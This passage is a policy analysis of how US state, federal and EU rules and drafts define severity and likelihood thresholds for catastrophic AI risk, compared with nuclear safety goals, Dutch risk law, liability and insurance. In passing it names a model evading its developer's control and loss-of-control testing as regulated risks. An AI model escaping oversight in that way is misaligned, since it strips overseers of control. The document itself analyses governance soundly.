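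California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The law doesn't set a numeric threshold for the probability of that harm.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Illinois enacted its own law, SB 315, in 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that across the states, the most demanding bills have failed and more modest ones that mirror industry practice have passed.

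The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on the providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and providers can choose to show that they meet those duties by following the Code of Practice. A company that signs the Code writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and goes ahead with a model only if it judges that the model meets them. The Code sets no common figure for severity or probability.

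The United States has no comparable federal law. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed an AI safety accord, but it is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The most developed bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. *The Frontier Act* (2026), from Trahan's office, uses the same severity figures as California's law and the same phrase, "foreseeable and material". Outside assessors would judge whether a developer's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

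Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which Politico first reported on October 16. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) calls the proposal an early, private draft that borrows language from California's laws.

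In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty to take reasonable precautions. Reuters could not immediately determine what would count as "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. It compares these levels to the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories, which depend on how bad an uncontrolled release would be, not how likely it is. The proposal contains no casualty figure or probability.

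| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Over 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | No common figure | "Acceptable", by the developer's criteria |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Same as California | "Foreseeable and material" |
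| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | Same as California | "Foreseeable" and "imminent" |
| Senate duty of care | Under discussion in September | No figure reported | "Reasonable" precautions |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Proposal | To be set by agencies | None |

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill that comes closest to requiring a probability. It would have the Energy Department test models for the likelihood of events such as loss of control, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model.

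Lawmakers have a practical reason to put numbers on severity but not on likelihood. After a disaster, a court can count the dead and add up the damage, but it can't observe how probable the disaster was. The words lawmakers use for likelihood differ in meaning. Courts sometimes treat an unlikely harm as foreseeable if it would be bad enough, so "foreseeable" could well cover an annual risk of one percent or much less.

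"Imminent" is much more restrictive. An annual risk of 1 percent, spread evenly over the year, is a risk of about 0.08 percent in any month. Few people would call a disaster with that probability imminent. At 10 percent per year, the risk in any month is still only about 0.9 percent. A developer could therefore be at ten times the limit without giving the government grounds to act under Anthropic's draft, unless a judge read "imminent" very loosely.

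A legislature could keep its verbal standard and let a regulator attach a number to it. In American aviation, the regulation requires that catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems be "extremely improbable", and separate official guidance interprets this as about one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI regulator could likewise publish guidance that treats an annual risk above one percent as "material", and could revise the figure as estimates improved, without new legislation.

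The regulator would have to choose the limit according to the severity of the harm it covers. California's definition of a catastrophe sets the bar at fifty deaths, far below the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast for smaller disasters averages 3.9 percent per year. By that forecast, the industry as a whole would exceed a one percent limit that used California's definition.

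### Who could stop a model

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer wrote a one percent limit into that framework, exceeding the limit could break the law. But the developer can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalties also give developers a good reason to leave numbers out, because vague commitments are much harder to violate.

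Anthropic also describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. A pledge in the policy may therefore have no legal force in California.

A $1 million fine is small for a leading developer. A company that takes in $100 million a day earns that much in about 15 minutes. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, describes a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, which is at most 1 percent of this company's daily revenue for each violation. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose AI up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company, 3 percent is about $1.1 billion. The European Commission can also require a provider to restrict or recall a model, so the EU's main weakness is the lack of a common standard.

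The federal bills would go further than fines. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The government would also learn about less serious events. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four triggers for reporting an incident require no harm, but that the government could act only on large events.

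Under Anthropic's draft, suspending a model would take more decisions. An evaluator that finds an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend it. Developers could pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

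| | Who sets the limit | Who declares a breach | What follows | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Its chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Delay, in two situations | Its board, after consulting the trust |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, in its framework | The attorney general, then a court | A fine of up to $1 million per violation | The developer, for its own framework |
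| FRONTIER Act | Congress | The commerce secretary | Suspension or restriction | Congress |
| Anthropic's draft | Congress | An evaluator, the Commerce Department and a judge | Suspension | Congress |

Anthropic's draft would take all four powers away from the developer, which the company's own policy doesn't do. A judge would also protect companies from arbitrary or political suspensions, a real concern for a company that the government forced to suspend its most advanced models in June. But the government would need convincing evidence of a near-term disaster, and most of the uncertainty about AI is about dangers whose timing nobody can predict.

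Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. The draft would also replace state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. California could then no longer set stricter standards on those subjects.

California is considering stronger powers. Recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on November 18 would have the state set baseline standards, order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build its own successors, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A stricter bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence and require government approval for advanced models, with prison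 terms of up to 20 years for some violations, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill would be highly binding, but it restricts what a system can do and doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability.

In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups demanded above all that the government, rather than companies, set mandatory standards. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws. Trump has suggested that he wouldn't sign new AI rules. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need substantial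 Republican support.

### The legal status of nuclear safety goals

Nuclear power is a common precedent for a limit on AI risk, but the best-known American numbers aren't legal limits. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in a policy statement. One goal is that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the average neighbour's risk of dying promptly in an accident, which is an added risk of about 1 in 2 million per year. To help judge whether plants meet such goals, the NRC uses a benchmark for core damage of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. A plant whose estimate exceeds that benchmark hasn't broken the law for that reason alone.

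The estimates do affect decisions about individual plants, as well as those about new requirements for the whole industry. An operator can cite them when it asks to change its plant, and is more likely to get permission if the change raises the estimated frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per year.

The binding rules mostly limit things that engineers can measure or calculate for a specified accident. For example, the emergency cooling system of an ordinary reactor must keep the metal around the fuel below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit after a pipe breaks, however unlikely the break is. A plant's licence also contains operating limits. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, no more than one gallon of cooling water per minute may leak from an unidentified source. If the operator can't fix a larger leak within four hours, it must begin shutting down the reactor. Only the NRC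 can approve a permanent change to that limit.

A nuclear reactor shuts down when a measurement passes a set limit, whether or not people agree on the probability of a meltdown. An AI regulator could write similar limits, such as a maximum share of test attacks that get past the safeguards, or a rule that training stops if the monitoring system fails for an hour. A one percent limit on catastrophic risk could help the regulator decide how strict to make these limits, much as Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds. However, nuclear engineers understand how a leak can lead to a meltdown, and nobody knows as well which measurements would warn of an AI catastrophe.

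A probability can be a legal limit, as it is in the Netherlands. Since 2004, Dutch law has required that a person staying permanently in a home, school or other vulnerable building would have at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying in an accident at a nearby hazardous facility. The government prescribes the calculation method and the software, so a company can't pass by choosing a more convenient model. The method may still be wrong, but every company has to use the same one.

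The Dutch method relies on decades of data about how often tanks and pipes fail. An AI regulator could prescribe a method today, which would prevent some of the manipulation that is possible when companies make their own estimates. But the regulator would have to choose many of the values by judgment, and a serious mistake in the official method would affect every developer.

### Liability as a substitute for a limit

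Instead of setting a limit, a government could make developers pay for the harm they cause and let them decide how much to spend on safety. This works well for ordinary accidents but much less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it has.

Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and causes $10 trillion of damage. A million deaths would cost that much at $10 million per life, which is somewhat below the values that American regulators use. The developer would go bankrupt after paying at most a tenth of the damage, and probably less, since the disaster would also destroy much of its value. If $p$ is the annual probability of the disaster, $D$ the damage and $W$ the company's wealth, the expected costs are

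$$\text{society: } p \times D \qquad \text{company: } p \times \min(D, W)$$

Suppose a safeguard would cut $p$ from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It would save society $0.005 \times \$10$ trillion, or $50 billion a year. If the developer must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, the safeguard saves the developer only $0.005 \times \$1$ trillion, or $5 billion a year. A safeguard that costs $20 billion a year would therefore be worth it to society, but the developer would lose money by adopting it.

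A negligence rule helps somewhat, because a company that took reasonable care owes nothing. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. By that test the developer should adopt the $20 billion safeguard. But if it doesn't, its expected liability is 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion a year, which is less than the safeguard costs. A duty of reasonable care could fail for the same reason if lawsuits were the only way to enforce it.

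Liability also takes effect after the harm, so it can't compensate anyone for human extinction. After smaller disasters, victims have to prove the AI model caused the damage, which may be difficult if the developer holds the evidence. A House draft from October 2026 would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes civil liability for defence contractors that knowingly conceal serious risks or recklessly disregard warning signs.

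The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that a developer pays for part of the catastrophic risk while it still has the money. In the example, $9 trillion of the damage would go unpaid. If 100 such accidents happened for every catastrophe, courts would have to award $90 billion in punitive damages for each one to make up the difference. A court would have to justify its estimate of that ratio, which is much the same problem as estimating the probability of a catastrophe from near misses.

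Companies might accept more regulation in exchange for protection from lawsuits. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues against this trade, so a developer that complied with federal rules could still be sued. This seems right while the rules are vague. If a developer could satisfy the law by calling its own risk acceptable, protection from lawsuits would remove one of the few consequences of being wrong.

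### Insurance and the price of a disaster

A government could require developers to buy insurance before they release a model. Weil argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that insurers could lose their own money if they underestimated the risk, whereas a developer that picks its own auditor creates a conflict of interest. Insurers could also demand safeguards as a condition of cover, and a developer couldn't release a model that no insurer would cover.

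Outsiders could use an insurance premium to estimate roughly how likely the insurer thinks a disaster is. Suppose a developer pays $750 million a year for a policy that pays out $50 billion after a disaster that does at least that much damage. If a third of the premium covers the insurer's costs and profit, the remaining $500 million is 1 percent of the payout, so the insurer seems to think the annual risk is about 1 percent. A regulator could compare the insurer's estimate with the developer's own.

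But the insurer loses the same $50 billion whether the disaster costs $50 billion or $10 trillion, so no one can infer the chance of the larger disaster from the premium. Insurers couldn't solve this by offering more cover, because all American property and casualty insurers together have a financial cushion of roughly $1 trillion, which they also need for hurricanes, fires and car crashes. A shared flaw could also lead to claims from several AI developers at once. And insurers have no better record of past AI catastrophes than anyone else, so they might charge far too much or, if they were competing hard for customers, far too little.

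Nuclear operators may not have enough money to pay for a major accident, so American law spreads the cost across the industry and caps it. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, the operator of a large plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. This gives every operator a financial interest in the safety of the others. The law caps the industry's total liability at about $16 billion and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate victims for damage above that. The public therefore bears much of the risk of the worst accidents, as it would with AI.

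*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes a more modest step. It suggests that the US government have insurers price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to do for hypothetical terrorist attacks. The government could specify a scenario, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down a region's power grid, and ask insurers what it would cost them. Their answers would reveal gaps in coverage and help lawmakers set a severity figure with a better basis than a round $1 billion.

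The government could go further and charge each developer for the expected harm that it couldn't pay for. This would require an estimate of how likely a disaster is, which can't be inferred from its cost. In the example with $9 trillion of unpaid damage, a developer with a 1 percent annual risk would owe $90 billion a year, and one with a 0.1 percent risk would owe $9 billion. The developer would have a strong reason to make its models safer, but an equally strong reason to dispute the risk estimate.
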